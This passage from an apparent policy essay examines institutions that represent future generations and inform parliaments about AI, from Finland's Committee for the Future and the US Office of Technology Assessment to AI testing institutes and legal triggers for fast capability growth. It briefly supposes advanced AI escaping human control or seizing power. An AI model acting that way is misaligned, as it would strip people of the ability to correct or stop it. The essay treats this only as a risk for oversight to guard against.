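The European Commission's *Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness* (March 2026) applies softer versions of these ideas to the whole European Union. The Commission drew on a citizens' panel and promises an index of fairness between generations, checks on how its main proposals would affect young people, and a progress report in early 2028. It has also asked its ethics advisers for recommendations on AI and "fair digital futures". That request is the most direct link between AI and the work on future generations, but it will produce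 advice on a broad subject, and the strategy creates no commissioner for the future.

Euronews' *European Commission presents intergenerational fairness strategy* (2026) describes the strategy as non-binding. Campaigners welcomed its aims but wanted more definite commitments (The Good Lobby, *Europe's first intergenerational fairness strategy falls short on action*, 2026). Much of the strategy deals with housing, pensions, skills and loneliness among people already alive. That helps it win support, but a fairer deal between today's young and old could still let both groups pass burdens on to people born later.

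UN member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024 and agreed to review it at a high-level meeting during the General Assembly session that begins in 2028. The European Commission has timed its progress report to inform that review. Business News Wales' *Wales Marks 10 Years of Future Generations Commissioner Role* (2026) reports that the UN has also created a Special Envoy for Future Generations, inspired by Wales. An envoy has no power over governments but, unlike any Welsh official, can raise AI with many of them at once.

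### Trusteeship

The political theorist Dennis Thompson argues, in a passage that Smith quotes, that the living are trustees of the democratic process. He says their minimum duty is to try to leave future citizens at least as much capacity to make collective decisions as present citizens have. Trustees can do this without guessing whether people in 2080 will want more forests or more cities.

The idea of a trustee for future people suits AI better than most ideas about future generations. Suppose a government plans to let a single AI system run its courts, tax collection and army, and later governments could not reverse this. The plan might make everyone richer, but a trustee should still object because future voters would lose the ability to change course. The same reasoning applies to people alive today, who would lose that ability too.

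Thompson's principle also counts against permanent restrictions. A constitutional ban on advanced AI that no later parliament could lift would reduce future citizens' choices, so a trustee would prefer a pause that parliament must renew every few years. But if advanced AI could escape human control altogether, letting the pause lapse once could end everyone's choices. The trustee would therefore need a forecast of that risk before deciding how easy the pause should be to lift.

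Smith adds a more demanding version, also from Thompson. If citizens today have too little control, they should try to give future citizens as much control as they can without losing any of their own. This limits what the living can be asked to give up, but it is hard to apply to AI. Nobody has a measure of a country's capacity to make collective decisions, so a company and its critics could each claim that their plan preserved more of it.

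### Caney's reforms

Caney proposes a package of five reforms:

- An independent council of experts would report on long-term trends.
- Governments and opposition parties would publish a "manifesto for the future" in response.
- Parliament would set aside days to debate the manifestos.
- A select committee would examine the future effects of all government policy and could propose amendments.
- Local councils of citizens would feed in their own concerns and criticisms.

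The reforms set what elected politicians must discuss but leave the decisions to them, so present voters lose very little power. Caney also thinks poverty and insecurity encourage people to focus on the present, so better wages might help future generations as much as a new committee would.

The manifestos could be useful for AI. If the expert council reported a serious chance of large job losses by 2035, each party would have to explain its response, and voters could see which parties changed their plans when the forecast changed. The annual timetable is a weakness because, at the recent pace that METR measured, the length of task that AI agents can complete would double more than three times between debates. Parliament would need a way to call an extra debate when an agreed signpost appeared.

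Nothing in the package forces a government to act, either. Caney accepts that no reform will fully remove the disadvantage future people face because they are absent.

### A chamber chosen by lot

The philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill have proposed an upper house of the legislature whose sole job is to look after the interests of future people. They would start with an advisory assembly of citizens chosen by lot. Members chosen this way don't have to win elections, which removes one motive for short-sightedness, but they can still be selfish, poorly informed or open to persuasion by lobbyists.

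An upper house with a veto could block a law that exempted AI companies from paying for accidents. But a veto would not help if the lower house passed no law on AI, which may be the most dangerous choice. The upper house would therefore also need the right to introduce bills and force a vote on them.

The accountability problem is most serious for the chamber, since neither living nor future voters could remove its members. One compromise would let it delay a bill for a year and require the lower house to publish its reasons before voting again, which would leave the final decision with the elected house. A year's delay might be all the power the chamber needed over a decision to release a dangerous model within weeks, provided that the release required parliament's permission.

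### Impact statements for posterity

John and MacAskill also want governments to publish posterity impact assessments, which would describe a proposal's likely effects on future generations, as environmental assessments do for wildlife. Several countries already do something similar on a smaller scale. The European Commission lists Germany's youth check, Italy's assessment of effects on different generations and the Dutch "generation test".

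Wales illustrates some of the risks. Officials who must write a paragraph about the future can write it after they have made the decision. The inspector and Drakeford would also have assessed the M4 road very differently. Assessments of AI would vary even more, and a ministry could pick whichever forecast suited it.

A better statement on an AI bill would give the probabilities of the main outcomes with and without the bill, and say which of them later governments could not reverse. It would report how much outside forecasters disagreed. It would also name something that should happen within two years if the ministry was right, so that parliament could check. It should list harm to people alive today alongside harm to people born later, since being able to vote does not make a disaster in 2030 any less serious for its victims.

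### Constitutional duties and the German climate ruling

A new government can abolish an office more easily than it can repeal a constitutional duty. More than a third of EU countries mention future generations in their constitutions or have special institutions for them, according to the European Commission. Germany's constitution requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life, "also in responsibility for future generations".

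In March 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court used this clause in a case that several people, many of them young, had brought against the country's climate law. The law set a target of cutting emissions by 55 per cent by 2030, compared with 1990, but said too little about the years afterwards. The court reasoned that:

1. The constitution obliges Germany to reach climate neutrality.
2. Only a limited amount of carbon dioxide can be emitted before then.
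3. The law would let Germany use up most of that amount by 2030.
4. The cuts after 2030 would therefore have to be drastic, and would restrict almost every kind of freedom, because almost everything people do still causes emissions.

The state was thus limiting the complainants' future freedom by what it allowed now. The judges ordered parliament to set out the path after 2030. Within months, parliament had raised the 2030 target to 65 per cent and moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

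Although the ruling was a victory for future generations, the judges said that people not yet born do not have individual rights. The claim succeeded because the young complainants would themselves live through the 2030s and 2040s. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to sue over AI, because most of the possible victims are also already alive. The court also said that when the science is uncertain, lawmakers must take account of reliable signs that serious or irreversible damage is possible.

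Other parts of the reasoning would be much harder to apply to AI. The German clause protects nature and animals, and an AI that destroyed jobs or seized power might damage neither. The judges also had a carbon budget, so they could estimate how much freedom would be left after 2030, but nobody can calculate how much AI development a country can safely allow.

Without such a budget, people suing over AI would probably have to argue that the state was failing in its duty to protect their lives and health. The climate complainants also made that argument, but it failed because the court gave parliament wide discretion over how to protect people. A parliament that wanted judges to police AI risk would have to set a legal limit for them to enforce, such as a maximum yearly chance of a catastrophic accident. The judges would then depend on forecasters to tell them whether the country had exceeded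 that limit.

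## Institutions that inform a democracy about technological futures

Judges who had to enforce a legal limit on AI risk would need somebody to measure the risk, as would ministers and legislators. A commissioner for future generations can press ministers and legislators to care about later consequences, but they also need somebody to tell them what those consequences are likely to be. Parliamentary future committees, technology assessment offices and AI testing institutes do this work, so they mainly address ignorance and misjudgement rather than neglect.

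### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described why this work is hard. When a technology is new, people could easily change its course, but they don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

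*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains both halves of the dilemma. A new technology is still changing, and its effects appear only once people have built it into products and reorganised their work around it. By then, many of those people would lose something if it changed, so they resist.

Genus and Stirling complain that scholars often cite Collingridge's dilemma but neglect his remedies, which do not rely on better prediction. He wanted societies to keep several technical options open, prefer systems that tolerate mistakes, and avoid depending on a few very large installations that are expensive to replace.

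Suppose a health service lets one company's AI run all its appointments. If a serious flaw emerges five years later, replacing the system will cost £80 million. Keeping a second supplier in some hospitals would cost an extra £8 million but cut the replacement cost to £20 million. If the chance of a serious flaw is 20 per cent, the expected cost is £16 million with one supplier and £12 million with two. The second supplier is worth paying for only if the chance is above about 13 per cent, so the health service needs only a rough forecast of that chance.

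The remedy is harder to apply to the most advanced AI. Having many developers keeps a country from depending on one company, but it also gives regulators more companies to watch, any of which could release a dangerous model.

### Finland's Committee for the Future

The Finnish parliament set up its Committee for the Future in 1993, during a severe recession that followed the collapse of the Soviet Union. Two members with academic backgrounds, Eero Paloheimo and Martti Tiuri, had campaigned for it, and 167 of the 200 members had signed Paloheimo's motion. Support was weaker when parliament decided whether to make the committee permanent. The Constitutional Law Committee voted 13 to 4 against, but the full parliament approved the change by 96 votes to 73.

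The committee has 17 members, who come from the parties in proportion to their seats. Its main job is to take part in a formal exchange with the government:

1. Once in each four-year term, the government chooses a theme, such as ageing or the future of work, and publishes a report on it, usually around the middle of the term.
2. The committee hears dozens of experts, more of them academics than is usual in the Finnish parliament, and writes a reply about as long as the report.
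3. The reply can include resolutions. Once the full parliament approves them, they become general instructions to the government.
4. The government reports every year on how it has responded. A resolution stays in force, even after an election, until the committee ends it.

The last step makes it harder for a new government to forget what its predecessor promised. But Koskimaa and Raunio (2020), in *Encouraging a longer time horizon*, identify two weaknesses. The committee usually finishes its reply at the very end of the term, when parliament is busy with other things. The resolutions also tend to be vague and to cover several ministries, so it is hard to check whether anyone has carried them out.

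The committee spends most of its effort on projects it chooses itself. The Parliament of Finland's *Committee for the Future* lists studies of genetic engineering, Russia and "black swans" (surprising events with large effects). Party discipline is weak, and the meetings resemble an academic seminar. With four staff and about €70,000 a year for research, the committee produced 76 publications between 2000 and 2018.

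Koskimaa and Raunio read the committee's documents and interviewed 14 insiders to find out whether its work affects policy. Between 2000 and 2018 the committee sent 82 opinions to other committees, only one of them about legislation. Its reports rarely attract much attention in parliament, although interviewees said ministries read them. Most of its influence is indirect, through members who use what they learn there in their other work. Four of the six prime ministers appointed since 2000 had served on the committee, and one of them, Jyrki Katainen, said the committee had significantly affected his later priorities.

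The prime ministers are weaker evidence than they seem, because the committee may attract politicians who already think about the long term. *A More Future-Oriented Legislature?* (Hanretty and Koskimaa, 2025) addresses part of this problem by comparing the same people's speeches before, during and after their time on the committee. Membership added roughly one sentence about the future to every 300 sentences they spoke in the full parliament. This effect is small, and a change in what members said doesn't show that they voted differently.

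Koskimaa and Raunio (2024), in *Political Institutions and Long-Term Policymaking*, are more positive about the committee's effect on how Finland does foresight. They think it has drawn in more researchers and campaigners, exposed the government's long-range plans to scrutiny, and given citizens a way to take part. One of their interviewees said that in Sweden, by contrast, new governments have usually stopped their predecessors' foresight projects. Even so, Koskimaa and Raunio call the committee's direct effect on policy "selective at best".

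### Whether a future committee must be weak to survive

Nine other national parliaments created future committees or research centres between 2012 and 2021. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Proactive parliaments* (2025) reports that their roles and effects vary. *Curtailing political short-termism in legislatures* (Koskimaa and Raunio, 2023) compares all ten bodies with three that failed, and concludes that there is a trade-off between influence and survival. Other politicians feel threatened by a strong body and close it, as happened to the commissioners in Israel and Hungary. The Finnish committee has lasted partly because politicians don't see it as a threat. Germany's parliament twice rejected a full committee for the future because existing committees feared that it would override them.

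The pattern is plausible, but 13 cases are too few to establish it. The third failure, a commission in Argentina's senate, could only advise, yet it closed within months when the government changed. Most of the surviving institutions are also too new to provide much evidence.

Chile may be an exception. Its senate committee, founded in 2012, brought about the creation of a science ministry, and United Nations University reports that Chile has passed laws on several topics the committee raised. If so, a committee for the future can affect legislation and survive, at least in a parliament where enough members want it to.

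### The US Office of Technology Assessment

American legislators wanted their own technical advice because they depended on experts from the executive branch, who were often asking Congress to fund their own programmes. Congressman Chuck Mosher said Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned". In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to give early indications of the probable benefits and harms of new technologies.

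The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* describes an organisation with unusual legal powers. Its board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, could subpoena witnesses and documents, and executive agencies had to supply information on request. Committee chairs could ask for studies, including on behalf of the minority party's senior member. The office set out the options and their likely effects but did not tell Congress which to choose.

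Over two decades the office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other publications. *On the Edge* (1995), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics, reported that the office had a 1995 budget of $21.97 million, employed 190 people and issued around 50 publications a year. That is about $440,000 per publication, though the budget also paid for other work, such as briefing committees and testifying.

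Critics said the office's careful reviews made it slow, with some reports taking 18 months or more and appearing after Congress had decided. They also called it biased. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a think tank, accused some of the office's staff of trying to discredit President Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles. Three reviewers chosen by the office's director had praised its study of the shield, though the foundation described them as unsympathetic to missile defence. Rush Holt, who later served in Congress, said the technology clearly would not have worked as claimed. An honest report on a contested weapon will anger one side, so anger alone doesn't show that the office was biased.

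In 1995, the new Republican majority wanted a smaller government, and the congressman in charge of the relevant budget argued that other agencies could do the work of the Office of Technology Assessment. That argument prevailed, and Congress cut off the office's funding. A plan to keep a smaller version within another agency failed. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* points out that the objections closely resembled those raised before the office existed, which suggests that its performance was not the main reason for closing it.

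Congress never repealed the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so it could reopen the office by funding it again. The House of Representatives voted $6 million to do so in 2019, but the final budget left the money out. Congress had by then turned to its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, which produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019 and then set up a larger science office.

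A board with equal numbers from both parties did not save the Office of Technology Assessment, because the majority in Congress decided its budget each year. Funding a new office for several years at a time would give it some protection.

### The European offices that survived

European parliaments copied the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) and kept their versions. EPTA, the European network of these bodies, credits the OTA with pioneering technology assessment. EPTA's *Full Members* lists 14 members, and the United States is now only an associate.

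According to EPTA's *Organisational rules*, the bodies take several forms. Some are permanent committees of legislators, like Finland's, some are units within a parliament's administration, and some are independent institutions that advise parliament. Legislators are more likely to use work they helped to produce, but they have little time to produce it. An independent institution can criticise more freely, although Sweden's futures researchers lost contact with decision-makers as they became more independent.

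Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology tries to keep close ties with both politicians and scientists. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (2025) reports that the office's board includes members of both houses and outside experts recommended by the national academies. The board meets quarterly to advise on research topics, and parliamentary committees can also request work on subjects that interest them. This makes it easier for the office to produce work in time to be useful.

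The European offices already study AI. EPTA's joint report for 2024 was about AI and democracy, and a German project covers the potential and risks of AI agents. But offices like these mostly use published research and expert interviews, which work well for a subject such as antibiotic resistance and less well for AI, because companies hold much of the best evidence about it.

### Bodies that assess AI

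State AI institutes try to get that evidence by testing the models themselves. Britain announced the first, now called the AI Security Institute, in November 2023, and other countries followed. Testing is the British institute's main purpose, whereas the 1972 law barred the OTA from running test facilities. But the institute has relied on agreements with companies, so a developer that dislikes its results could give it less time with the next model or less access to it. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and demand documents about them.

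The *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and ways to reduce those risks. Around 100 experts contributed to the first full edition in January 2025, with advisers nominated by about 30 countries. The report doesn't recommend policies, which makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to accept the same summary of the evidence. A yearly report soon proved too slow, so the team began publishing shorter updates between editions.

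The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments, and produce a yearly summary for an international meeting on AI governance. The panel covers only non-military uses of AI. It can give countries without a testing institute advice from a source other than the US government, the Chinese government or an AI company, but it cannot make companies open their records or governments respond to its findings.

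### What parliaments did in autumn 2026

On 13 October 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee held a hearing in three parts. UK Parliament's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists the witnesses. The committee first heard from Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, and three others who work on AI and its safety. It then questioned representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and finally heard from the director of the AI Security Institute and two senior officials.

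This order let members of parliament put the warnings of former AI company employees to the companies within an hour, then ask officials what the government would do. UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) quotes the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, as saying officials had admitted that the government "has still not decided how or when it will act".

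The hearing was better for exposing disagreements than for getting data. Three of the four company witnesses were heads or vice-presidents of policy, so they could explain their employers' positions but were less likely to know the details of a training run. Nobody appeared as a labour economist or a futures researcher, so the committee would have to look elsewhere for a range of scenarios about jobs. It has time to do so because the inquiry will stay open. Members plan to return to unanswered questions and track what happens to their recommendations.

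Lithuania's Committee for the Future gave an opinion on a bill that would put the EU's AI Act into effect there. Its Finnish model has nearly always avoided giving opinions on bills. ELTA's *Ateities komitetas* (2026), a press release from the Lithuanian parliament dated 24 September, reports that the committee broadly supported the bill. The committee also asked for a yearly report to parliament, a public map showing which regulator has which expertise, and a wider evaluation later. If regulators turned out to lack money, staff or technical knowledge, the government would have to propose specific remedies.

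These modest administrative proposals would help with the Collingridge dilemma, even though they contain no forecast of what AI will be able to do. A yearly report gives parliament a regular chance to notice that a law is failing before companies and ministries have fully adjusted to it. The proposals went to the economic committee in charge of the bill, so their effect depends on whether that committee and then parliament adopt them.

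In November the European Parliament called for an AI observatory. Such a body could collect evidence of AI's progress and effects from across the EU, but without a right to see company data it would have to rely mostly on what companies chose to publish.

| Body | Access to company data | Independence | Speed | Who has to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland's Committee for the Future | No special access | Members from all the larger parties, who set their own agenda | One main reply every four years | The government, every year |
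| UK AI Security Institute | Tests models by agreement | Part of the government | Can test a model around its release | Nobody |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Mostly published evidence | Outside experts, with advisers nominated by governments | Yearly, with shorter updates | Nobody |
| UN scientific panel | No right to it | Experts serving as individuals | Yearly | Nobody, though governments discuss its work |
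| UK Commons committee | Can question company staff | Members from several parties | Can hold hearings at short notice | The government, normally within two months |
| Lithuania's Committee for the Future | Only through regulators | Members of parliament | Follows the bill's timetable | The committee in charge of the bill |

The AI Security Institute has the best access to AI models but no power to make a minister answer, while the parliamentary committees with that power see the least data. The simplest improvement would be for the institute to send its main findings to the Commons committee at the same time as to ministers, with a confidential version where the details would help criminals. The government would then have to explain to parliament what it intended to do. The institute would also become a little more independent, because ministers could no longer keep an unwelcome result to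 themselves.

### AI as a foresight tool

Public bodies can also use AI to do some of this forecasting. The Finnish committee was early to try it. In April 2021 it invited Muskie and Saara, two characters created with the language model GPT-3, to a meeting about the UN's development goals. In 2025 it published an AI-assisted study of humanoid robots up to the 2040s.

The most obvious benefit of AI forecasting is lower cost. Persuading 30 skilled forecasters to answer 500 questions about a bill would take months, but an AI system can answer them in an afternoon, and again whenever the bill changes. A small parliamentary office could then afford conditional forecasts for many policies, and the opposition could produce its own.

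AI forecasts have quickly become more accurate. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported results from ForecastBench, its ongoing comparison of human and AI forecasts. Superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of about 0.08 and the best AI model about 0.10 (lower is better). Extrapolating the trend suggested that models would match superforecasters around the end of 2026. Much more capable models have been released since then, so that gap is a poor guide to how well AI could forecast for a ministry today. But for models, as for people, accuracy on short-range questions is weak evidence of accuracy about 2050.

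A ministry can test a model fairly by recording its forecasts now and scoring them later, alongside those of people who answered the same questions on the same day. Past events don't provide a fair test because the model may already know the outcome. For example, a model that has read about the 2008 financial crisis can "predict" it from what it read.

A more serious danger is that everybody will make the same mistake. When many people forecast independently, their errors partly cancel out. If 100 forecasters' errors are completely unrelated, the typical error of their average is a tenth of one forecaster's. In general, for n forecasters whose errors all have the same size and the same correlation r with one another, the typical error of the average is

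√(r + (1 − r)/n)

times that of a single forecaster. If r is 0.2, averaging 100 forecasts cuts the error by 54 per cent. If r is 0.8, which might describe 100 runs of one AI model, it cuts the error by only 10 per cent. A hundred answers would look like a large panel but be worth little more than one.

AI could narrow scenarios in the same way. A language model learns from what people have written, so when an official asks for four futures of work, it may well return the four most familiar ones. If ten ministries ask the same model, they may all prepare for the same futures and be unprepared for the same unexpected events. The model's developer also stands to benefit from some of those futures, such as one in which governments regulate AI lightly.

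Officials can reduce these risks by writing their own scenarios before asking the AI what they have missed. They can also use models from different companies and publish their prompts and the answers, so that an opposition party or a union can ask for missing scenarios to be added. Citizens who know a neighbourhood or a trade well would still contribute knowledge that nobody has written down.

### Whether slow institutions can keep up

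These institutions may be too slow for AI. Finland's next parliamentary election is due in April 2027. If the new government follows the usual timetable, it will publish its report on the future in 2029, and the committee will reply in early 2031. Kokotajlo gives even odds that AI research will be automated by the end of 2028, before the report is out. The OTA's slower studies would have the same problem. At the recent pace, the length of task that AI agents can complete would double about five times during an 18-month study.

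The objection is weaker for AI's slower effects. If hospitals and courts take a decade to adopt AI, a committee that reports every four years can still influence how they do it. But a law that takes three years to pass, as the EU's AI Act did, would come too late for a dangerous capability that appears within months.

The best reply is that a parliament can do the slow work of legislating beforehand. It could pass a law now that gives its testing institute standing powers to inspect the most capable models and requires companies to report how much AI is speeding up their own research. The law could name a trigger, such as an AI system completing a month of research without help. Once the institute confirmed that the trigger had been met, the minister would have two weeks to publish a response, which parliament would debate. At the recent pace, the length of tasks AI can complete grows by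 about 10 per cent in two weeks, compared with more than a thousandfold in three years.

Standing powers also fit Collingridge's advice to keep options open, because they make later correction easier without requiring anyone to predict exactly what will go wrong. But the lawmakers would still have to choose a trigger for systems that do not exist yet. They could fix the inspection powers and the duty to respond in law, and let parliament revise the trigger each year. Any emergency power to stop a model's release should lapse after a few months unless parliament renews it, since a government could otherwise use it against a company it disliked.

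Quarterly reporting would also be too slow, because a company could pass the trigger the day after filing and not have to report it for three months, almost long enough for another doubling. The law should require companies to tell the institute within days of passing the trigger, even if they only use the model internally.
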